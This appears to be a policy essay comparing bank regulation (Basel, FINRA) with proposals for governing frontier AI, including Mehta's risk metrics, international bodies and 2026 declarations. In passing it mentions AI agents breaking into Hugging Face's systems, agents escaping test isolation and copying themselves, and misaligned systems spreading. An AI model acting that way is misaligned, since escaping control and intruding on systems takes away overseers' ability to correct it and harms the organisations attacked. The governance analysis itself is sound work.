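Macroprudential tools are best suited to the risks from AI agents used by banks. They can do less about the risk of a pathogen created with AI's help, because one developer can cause that disaster even if every other developer is careful. They might still help if several developers' models share a weakness, or if competition makes all developers cut corners at the same time. Such competition resembles a credit boom, in which each bank loosens its lending standards because the others have.

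### Mehta's proposal

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) tries to apply six mechanisms from banking to AI. The proposal starts with models that developers use internally, because these are often the most capable and face the fewest rules.

| In banking | Mehta's version for AI | Closest thing today |
|---|---|---|
| Capital based on risk | Safety work and restrictions that increase with a model's risk | None |
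| Surcharges for the most important banks | Stricter rules for "systemically important AI institutions" | The AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk |
| Countercyclical buffer | Rules that tighten when capabilities surge | None |
| Public disclosure | Reports on compute, tests and incidents | Parts of the AI Act; voluntary reports |
| Resolution plans | Plans for shutting down or retiring a model | Promises to pause in some developers' earlier policies |
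| Central banks' expert staff | A government unit with AI experts | AI security institutes, CAISI and the EU's AI Office |

A government coordinator in each country would collect reports of dangerous abilities and security failures and pass them to expert groups with plans ready. In the United States, Mehta suggests splitting this role between CAISI and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, but acknowledges that neither can compel developers to report. The scheme would therefore start as a voluntary pilot.

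The coordinator would decide how tightly to restrict a model from three measures. The main one estimates how much damage the model could do if it misbehaved:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 represents the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry so far. Mehta's example is an internal research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Multiplying that figure by the agent's autonomy (0.70) and reach (0.15) gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so the coordinator uses the top of the plausible range for both factors, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the result to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the strictest tier. Giving developers a worse score when they disclose less is one of the best ideas in the proposal.

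The other measures cover how much testing the model has had and how reliably it behaves safely. Testers have spent 1,680 hours trying to make the agent misbehave, but hours count for less if the testers work for the developer or have limited access. The developer's 1,200 hours count as 360, and the total is 588, below the minimum of 1,000. The agent also scores 0.62 for consistent safe behaviour, below the minimum of 0.75. It therefore loses its ability to change software that feeds into the company's products, can't get new users or tools, and has to undergo independent evaluation. Mehta describes all these thresholds as illustrative.

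The counterpart to the credit-to-GDP gap is a Capability Surge Index. It tracks how fast total effective compute-at-risk is rising across the most important developers, whether their models have crossed thresholds for dangerous abilities, and how fast agents' scores on standard tests are improving. If the index rose quickly, the coordinator would have to decide publicly whether to tighten the requirements for everyone, and explain its decision. The index would not trigger the buffer automatically. A dangerous test result, however, could lead to immediate restrictions.

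The index's main input is flawed because it measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system. Suppose five developers each have a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with autonomy of 1 and reach of 0.2. Their combined score is 10²⁶. If one developer makes its model twice as autonomous, that model still scores 1 for autonomy, but the other four fall to 0.5. This part of the index would then drop by 40%, to 6 × 10²⁵, just as capabilities jumped. The test results might still show the jump, but measuring autonomy on a fixed scale would be a simpler fix.

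Mehta also hopes that tighter rules would slow a race between developers. Banking offers only modest support for this hope. Borio reports that Spain made its banks set aside more in good years to cover losses, which made them more resilient but seems to have done little to slow the credit boom. Profits are high in a boom, so banks can easily afford the extra capital. A leading AI developer could probably afford more testers just as easily, and only the limits on what it may do with its models would slow it much.

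The proposal is more convincing on shared weaknesses. The coordinator would look for links between developers, such as common training data, cloud providers, software tools and safety tests. If the same trick got past the restrictions on two companies' models within a short period, the coordinator would treat this as a warning about the whole industry. Neither company could easily spot this pattern alone. This monitoring doesn't depend on the three measures being accurate, so governments could try it first.

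### Differences of degree

Mehta lists several ways the comparison with Basel fails, but argues that AI regulators can still copy a mechanism's function without its form. How well this works depends on whether AI only makes a familiar regulatory problem harder or removes something the banking solution needs.

Banks have decades of data on defaults, but nobody has data on AI catastrophes, and a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low.

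But bank regulators also have little data on the crises they fear most. SUERF's *Clouds on the horizon of the global economy* puts the average length of a financial cycle, from one boom and bust to the next, at 16 to 20 years, so even a century of records covers only five or six. Supervisors compensate with stress tests, and AI testers can use simulated attacks and near misses such as the one at Hugging Face. These methods work reasonably well for cyberattacks, which range from minor to severe, but badly for a loss of control that no smaller incidents precede. Borio's point that stress tests can give false comfort applies to AI tests as well.

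A bank needs a licence to take deposits and depends on the central bank for payments and emergency loans. Supervisors can therefore stop a bank from operating, and taxpayers have an obvious claim to a say in how it's run. In most countries, a developer can train a frontier model without anyone's permission.

Governments could change this by passing laws that require a licence for the largest training runs and make cloud companies check for it, since developers can't do without computing power. It would be harder to recreate the bargain behind bank supervision, in which banks accept intrusive rules in return for public support. Governments might offer developers contracts or access to electricity and land, but a rich developer can manage without most of these.

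**Speed.** The Basel accords took years to agree and more years to apply:

| Accord | First proposal | Agreed | Planned date for full application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | December 1987 | July 1988 | End of 1992 | 5 years |
| Basel II | June 1999 | June 2004 | End of 2007 | 8½ years |
| Basel III, first part | December 2009 | December 2010 | January 2019 | 9 years |
| Basel III, last part | December 2014 | December 2017 | January 2027, later January 2028 | 13 years |

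Basel I took five years, which is slow but tolerable when a financial cycle lasts 16 to 20 years. Mehta puts AI's cycles at weeks to quarters. If the length of the tasks AI can do kept doubling every four months, it would double 15 times in five years.

But bank regulators can move much faster once they have the powers. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut its countercyclical buffer from 1% to zero with immediate effect. An AI agreement could similarly settle who sets the thresholds and how, and let national authorities change them within days. Governments would still have to negotiate the first agreement, and AI capabilities may advance while they do.

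The Basel Committee knows which firms its standards cover, because a bank is fairly well defined. The Global City's *AI in financial services* (2026), a report for London's financial industry, says that rules such as Basel's apply to specific financial activities, whereas companies use AI for almost everything. It concludes that hard global rules for AI are impractical.

There is a good argument against one global rulebook for every use of AI, but a frontier standard would cover only the few companies that train the most capable models. Finance is also less clearly bounded than the contrast with AI suggests. The FSB reports that financial business outside banks reached $256.8 trillion in 2024 and grew twice as fast as banking. Borio calls the perimeter of regulation one of the toughest challenges, because strict rules for banks push risky lending elsewhere.

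Risk would probably spread beyond the regulatory perimeter faster in AI than in banking. A small developer may soon be able to build what only a frontier developer can build today, and it won't look like a frontier developer. Regulators would have to keep extending the standard to smaller companies, or accept that it only provides time to prepare.

### Differences of kind

No authority can call back a stolen copy of an AI model's weights or a pathogen that is already spreading. In a banking crisis, the authorities can stop the damage from spreading. When a sound bank runs short of cash, the central bank can lend it as much as it needs, because a central bank can create money. If the bank is insolvent, the authorities can sell it, close it or make its investors bear the losses. These measures are expensive and don't bring back everything people lose.

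The best reply is that many AI failures are reversible. A developer can switch off a model it runs on its own computers, and a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack. Mehta's shutdown plans would help in such cases, as resolution plans do for banks. But a shutdown plan works only on copies the developer controls, and Mehta concedes that emergency lending has no equivalent if a misaligned system spreads.

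A regulator can accept less risk of an irreversible AI catastrophe than of a bank failure. The once-in-a-thousand-years standard in the Basel formula is sensible for a bank because the financial system can survive an occasional bank failure. But if five AI developers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century would be about 39%.

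Frontier AI has no general buffer equivalent to bank capital, which absorbs losses whether they come from bad mortgages, fraud or something no regulator imagined. The Basel Committee defines resilience as the ability to withstand a shock "from whatever source". Its members can make banks safer by requiring more capital, even if they spend years arguing about how to measure risk.

AI safeguards mostly address more specific risks than bank capital does. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not stop an AI agent from breaking into a computer network. Extra tests and restrictions, which Mehta calls "buffers", make harm less likely but do not absorb it once it happens. Governments could require developers to hold money or insurance to pay for damage, which would give developers a reason to be careful. This requirement would not help much in a catastrophe, when the damage could exceed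 everything the company owns and the victims might be dead.

Isolation is probably the closest thing AI has to a general buffer like bank capital. A model that can't reach the outside world can't do much harm there, so a regulator wouldn't have to predict the exact danger. Capital is an imperfect buffer too, since it can't stop a bank run by itself. Outside the laboratory, patched software, good backups and the capacity to make vaccines quickly would also limit harm from unforeseen dangers.

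A model's isolation ends when its developer releases it, and can fail suddenly before then, as it did with OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Bank capital usually runs down more gradually. A bank that has lost half of its capital can still pay its depositors, and its supervisor can stop its dividends or make it raise more money before the rest is gone. An agent that has escaped its test environment may already have copied itself elsewhere by the time anyone notices. A regulator would therefore need the power to block the most dangerous models before a developer runs them, even internally, and the Basel ratios were never meant to provide that power.

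## Proposals for an AI standards body modelled on finance

An AI committee modelled on the Basel Committee could only agree on when national authorities should block a model. It couldn't block one itself, just as the Basel Committee can't close a bank. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have proposed several bodies for this kind of work. The proposals differ mainly in who sets the standard, who makes it binding, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

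Banking has an answer to each: the Basel Committee, national law, supervisors and peer reviewers, and penalties for banks or bad grades for countries.

### The proposals of 2023

Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, published *The AI Power Paradox* in August 2023. They proposed a scientific panel like the one on climate change, a way for the United States and China to avoid an arms race, and a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the FSB. The board would watch for threats from AI to global stability and coordinate the response to a crisis.

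The Basel Committee deals with banks through governments. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted their board to deal directly with the biggest technology companies, because they thought those companies mattered to global stability in the way the largest banks matter to finance. They left the rest to national regulators and existing standards bodies, and said little about what would happen to a company or government that ignored the board.

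Robert Trager and colleagues were much more specific about breaches. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), they proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, based on whether each country's regulators held developers to an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries advanced chips.

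The plan borrows from aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force. Aviation shows how such a plan can work. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator decided that Mexico's authorities did not supervise airlines to international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their American routes but not add new ones, whatever their own safety records. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023.

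AI is harder to keep out of a country than an aircraft, though. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part, and a ban on everything made with the help of such models would soon cover most trade. The chip controls look more practical, since few companies make the most advanced chips. But China would gain little from certification while the United States withheld many of those chips anyway.

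*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues, describes four possible international institutions: one to build scientific agreement about the risks, one to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, one to spread access to the technology, and one to do safety research. Separating these functions is useful because an institution suited to one may be poorly suited to another. For example, the disagreement that a scientific panel needs among its members could make it harder for a standard-setter to reach a decision.

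In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI, the easiest part of these proposals to carry out. The panel assesses evidence but doesn't set standards for developers.

### A forum led by the United States

In May 2026 OpenAI said it supported a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg, the body would work on safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. Including China made the proposal more ambitious than most that followed.

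Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave more detail in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his plan for a forum of government representatives, independent experts and others. The forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make AI technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules.

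The sanction for a breach under Altman's proposal is therefore loss of access, which the American government has shown it can impose. In June, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A country whose banks and hospitals depended on American models would have good reason to avoid losing access to them.

The threat of cutting off access to models is weak against the two groups that matter most, China and American developers. China has its own models, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs there. American developers can't be cut off from models they built themselves, so only their own government could make them comply. Altman wrote that the forum could also govern the laboratories, but it would need American law to do so.

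Altman cited aviation rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models. The agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants, but the Basel Committee does not inspect banks. As SiliconANGLE pointed out, frontier models are trained in data centres that outsiders can hardly see into, so a forum without inspectors would depend on what developers and governments told it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for something stricter, closer to the American regulator that approves aircraft.

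### FINRA and Hassabis's standards body

The other design from finance is a national body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit company that regulates American brokers. Congress allowed the industry to form this kind of body in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to join FINRA, pay its fees and obey its rules. FINRA inspects more than 3,000 firms and can fine a firm or bar a person from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

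At the G7 in June, Demis Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body, and on 14 July he published a design for one, modelled on FINRA. Developers would submit each frontier model up to 30 days before release, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then mandatory for any model released in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

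The workload seems manageable. If five developers each released six models a year and every review took 30 days, the body would be reviewing two or three models at a time. Every developer would also face the same delay, which should appeal to those who say they can't slow down alone.

The main weakness of Hassabis's plan is that it reviews models only before release. He published it two days before Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its systems, and the review would not have covered the internal model that OpenAI mainly blamed. FINRA has had a similar problem. It regulated Bernard Madoff's brokerage but had no authority over the advisory business through which he ran his fraud. Nguyen and colleagues want the AI body to have guaranteed access to internal models. Reviewing those models would be a much bigger job. If there were ten internal versions for every release, the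 same 30-day reviews would put about 25 models in the queue at once.

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. The administration was still debating it on 2 September, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). The White House had finished a separate framework for reviewing some frontier models before deployment, but had not published it.

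The plan would need legislation from Congress to work as FINRA does, because a statute requires brokers to join FINRA. A president could instead issue an executive order that uses existing powers, such as government purchasing and export controls, to push developers into joining. That obligation would be weaker, and the next president could cancel it.

### The companies' own authority

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but planned to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Nobody had said what enforcement powers the body would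 have.

The companies still call FINRA their model, but they have left out the SEC, which provides most of what makes FINRA effective. A broker expelled by FINRA loses its business, while a developer expelled by the Authority would lose only a badge. FINRA's power to expel also depends on the SEC. In November 2024 a federal appeals court provisionally stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't have the final say over who may stay in an industry.

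Government supervision also gives FINRA some protection from antitrust law. If three competitors privately agreed to hold back their best products for a month, prosecutors might reasonably suspect them of forming a cartel. Shared tests and incident reports carry much less legal risk than a joint delay, so the Authority might find it easiest to do the work that doesn't slow any company down.

Before 2002, the big American audit firms reviewed one another's work under a similar system. Deloitte & Touche gave Arthur Andersen a clean review weeks after the bankruptcy of Enron, whose accounts Andersen had audited. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors.

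Self-regulation has a better record in American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects and grades their plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits its success partly to the operators' fear that one more accident anywhere could put them all out of business. AI developers may have a similar fear after July. But the nuclear institute also had the backing of a government regulator that could shut down a plant, and the Authority has no such regulator behind it.

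### How a FINRA could feed a Basel Committee

FINRA regulates firms in one country, while the Basel Committee writes standards for governments. Hassabis's proposed body would resemble FINRA, so it would not be an international regulator, even if other countries admired its tests. But it could supply material to an international committee and later apply what that committee agreed.

For a test of hacking ability, this might work as follows:

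1. The American body tries several versions of the test on models from different developers, and drops the ones that are easy to game.
2. A government agency such as CAISI takes the results to a committee of foreign counterparts, without the classified details.
3. The committee agrees on a minimum: which test to use, how hard testers must try, and what result calls for stronger safeguards.
4. Each government puts the minimum into its own law. The United States lets its private body apply it, while the EU uses its AI Office.
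5. Officials from other countries check whether the national rules match.

Securities regulation already has links like these. The SEC belongs to the international organisation of securities regulators, and FINRA is an affiliate member.

Starting with an American body would be quick, and the first Basel accord began in a similar way, with a national proposal followed by a deal between two countries. But the first draft tends to suit whoever wrote it. Japan had to bargain hard in 1987 to get its banks' unrealised gains counted as capital, and a foreign AI developer would face the same difficulty with tests that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had helped to design.

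| | Who sets the standard | Who gives it force | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Officials from 28 jurisdictions | National law | Supervisors check banks; foreign officials check rules | Penalties for banks, bad grades for countries |
| Geotechnology Stability Board | Mostly existing regulators and standards bodies | National authorities | Not specified | Not specified |
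| Trager and colleagues' organisation | Governments together | National law, backed by trade rules | The organisation audits countries | Loss of trade and perhaps chips |
| Altman's forum | Governments and experts | Control of access to the technology | Not specified | Loss of access |
| Hassabis's body | A US body on FINRA's lines | Developers' consent, later a US requirement | The body tests models | No US release, once the scheme is compulsory |
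| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The companies | The companies' own promises | Probably the auditors it certifies | Not settled |

The 2026 proposals are stronger on testing models than the older ones, but none of them provides for checking governments. Such checking is the part of the Basel system that has no counterpart in FINRA, and Trager and colleagues' plan is the only one in the table built around it.

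### The September call and the Paris Declaration

In September, leaders and ministers from countries outside the United States and China signed a joint statement, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

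The last of these functions is a good addition to the Basel model, which has no alarm that requires its members to meet. But the signatories wanted governments only to "explore" such an institution, and they didn't say who would set the thresholds.

Twenty countries and the European Commission signed at first, and the list grew to 21 countries a day later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing at that point. Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Turkey had signed, but no leading frontier developer is based in any of the 21 countries. In Drezner's terms, the coalition lacked the largest markets, apart from the European Union through the Commission's signature.

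The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) has fewer government signatories but also includes companies. Nine governments signed it, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI.

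The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, without sensitive material, so that people can compare the results. Developers committed to being able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This is one of the more valuable commitments, since it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a developer only uses internally.

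The declaration comes closer to Basel on enforcement than the Seoul commitments did. The signatories committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. But many of the signing governments have no such standards for frontier models, and Britain has no authority that can enforce them. The signatories agreed only to consider whether a cooperation mechanism for early warnings would help. The declaration sets no date for the common framework and puts nobody in charge of it.

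### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to turn these texts into something the G20 can agree on. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the country an "honest broker" with good relations with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact, after the city that will host the G20 leaders' summit. The summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026).

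Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

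These are aims rather than standards. A regulator could check whether a developer reported an incident on time, but not whether "AI does what we want". Burnham said that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20's meeting in Miami in December, and he offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Whether the compact has much content will probably depend on the institute's technical work.

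According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on a Politico analysis, Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did after the 2008 financial crisis, when Britain last chaired the G20. The FSB dates from Brown's chairmanship.

Brown had several advantages that Burnham lacks. The crisis had already happened, and every government involved was paying for it. The leaders could also enlarge bodies that had existed for years, with staff and with members who had power over banks at home. Burnham is asking governments to act before the worst happens, through a body that doesn't exist. He has a year, which is a long time for diplomacy after a crisis but a short time to reach an agreement that the Basel Committee would recognise as a standard.

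Britain is also putting an international agreement before its own legislation, despite pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). By contrast, the US Congress had already ordered stricter domestic rules before the first Basel accord. There's a case for waiting, since a British law alone would reach few frontier developers. But a government would be more persuasive in asking others to adopt a standard if it had an authority ready to enforce that standard.

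### The American request and the Miami summit

The United States, which holds the G20 presidency in 2026, has asked for close to the opposite. Before it hosted the group's technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, considers this an effective position because the United States doesn't have to argue about particular rules if no body exists to write them.

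Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, also promoted the "Carolina Principles". According to prepared remarks seen by Rozen (2026), countries that signed them would agree to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations" and invest in research. Canada signalled it would argue for more attention to safety and public trust.

The G20 ministers ended their meeting with a consensus statement, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). A companion text, the AI Prosperity Objectives of the G20 (2026), opens with productivity, competitiveness and industrial growth. Neither document can stop a country from regulating AI, because the G20 has no power over its members. But governments cite the G20's agreed language at home, as Stan points out, so a sentence against new bodies would help opponents of regulation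 for years.

American policy is less consistent than the request suggests, since the administration was debating its own FINRA-style regulator that same week. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Axios (*EU tech chief*, 2026) that the two sides often end up addressing the same safety concerns. Donald Trump has called warnings of existential danger from AI a "HOAX" while acknowledging some of the technology's risks. The US government may object more to other countries writing the standards than to the standards themselves.

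If the United States would reject a new body, Britain could try to work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which it already coordinates. The United States helped to start the Network and still belongs to it, and the Paris signatories recognised its role in making test results comparable. The G20 could ask the Network to draft minimum standards. However, its members would still lack the power to commit their governments, and China is not a member.

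The G20 summit in Miami is due on 14 and 15 December (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026), after which Britain takes over the presidency. On 4 December a Russian diplomat said that negotiators disagreed over several parts of the draft declaration (RIA Novosti, *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД*, 2026). The Manchester Compact would be considerably harder to achieve if the declaration ruled out new AI bodies, but Burnham would be free to try if it did not mention them. Chatham House's Krasodomski thinks Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the support of both the United States and China (*How the UK should push for safer AI*, 2026).

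### Capture by industry

Critics of the FINRA model worry most about who pays. Before 2008, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies gave far too many good ratings. Nguyen and colleagues see the same danger in developers paying for their own evaluation. If three founding companies split the Authority's budget equally, one that disliked a finding could leave and cut the budget by a third.

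FINRA tries to limit conflicts of interest by having more public members than industry members on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because public members can acquire conflicts too. They would instead split up the work, with standard-writing funded from outside the industry, developers paying only for shared testing tools, and independent institutions testing the models. Developers would also have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

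This is a good design, but money from outside the industry is scarce. Even Brookings, which wants civil society to take part in setting AI standards, receives general donations from Google and Meta. One solution is a compulsory fee, which US law has required listed companies to pay since 2002 to support the private board that writes accounting standards. The money still comes from the industry, but no company can withhold it to punish the board. The same arrangement for AI would require an act of Congress.

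Excluding the industry altogether would be a mistake, because developers employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models. The Basel Committee similarly depends on banks for data and comments, but gives them no vote.

### Standards without enforcement

Brookings argues that a standard with voluntary compliance is only a suggestion. The newest company pledge does little to change that. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed ten principles on responsible development in early December, adding to their existing voluntary commitments.

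Supporters of a voluntary start can reply that nobody knows yet how to test frontier models well, so a compulsory test written now might be a bad one. Hassabis's plan would therefore make the process compulsory later, but the companies have no reason to hurry and can always say that the tests aren't ready. Congress could set a date in advance, after which no developer could release a frontier model without a review unless Congress voted for a delay.

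Nguyen and colleagues would also have the body certify a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring rather than a single test result, which can soon be out of date because developers update their models constantly. The body would say openly that early results are provisional. Under this approach, a regulator could penalise a developer for skipping a test or hiding a result, even before testers agree on what score is dangerous. But a developer could follow the process and still release a dangerous model.

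### Countries outside the room

Most countries have no frontier developer and would have little say in a US-led body, though a cyberattack would harm their hospitals and banks too. Nguyen and colleagues expect even close allies, such as the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan, to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. They propose reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups from the start.

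The usual argument for limiting membership is that small groups decide faster. The Basel Committee had members from only about a dozen countries when it wrote its first accord, and a body with all 193 UN members might never have finished it. Many countries without a seat later adopted its standards, but they could pick the parts that suited them, and a bank rule that fits a poor country badly mostly harms that country. Under Altman's forum, a government that rejected a standard it had no part in writing could lose access to models its economy relied on.

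Certification could be hard on poor countries too, if each one needed a team of expert regulators to pass. Under Trager and colleagues' design, a country where nobody trains frontier models could qualify more cheaply, by requiring a permit for large training runs and making its data centres report them. That would take a short law and a few officials. It is harder to settle what such a country gets in return, which is why diplomatic texts keep mentioning access to expertise. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration alongside Japan and France, but the declaration doesn't specify what help Sierra Leone would receive or who would pay for it.
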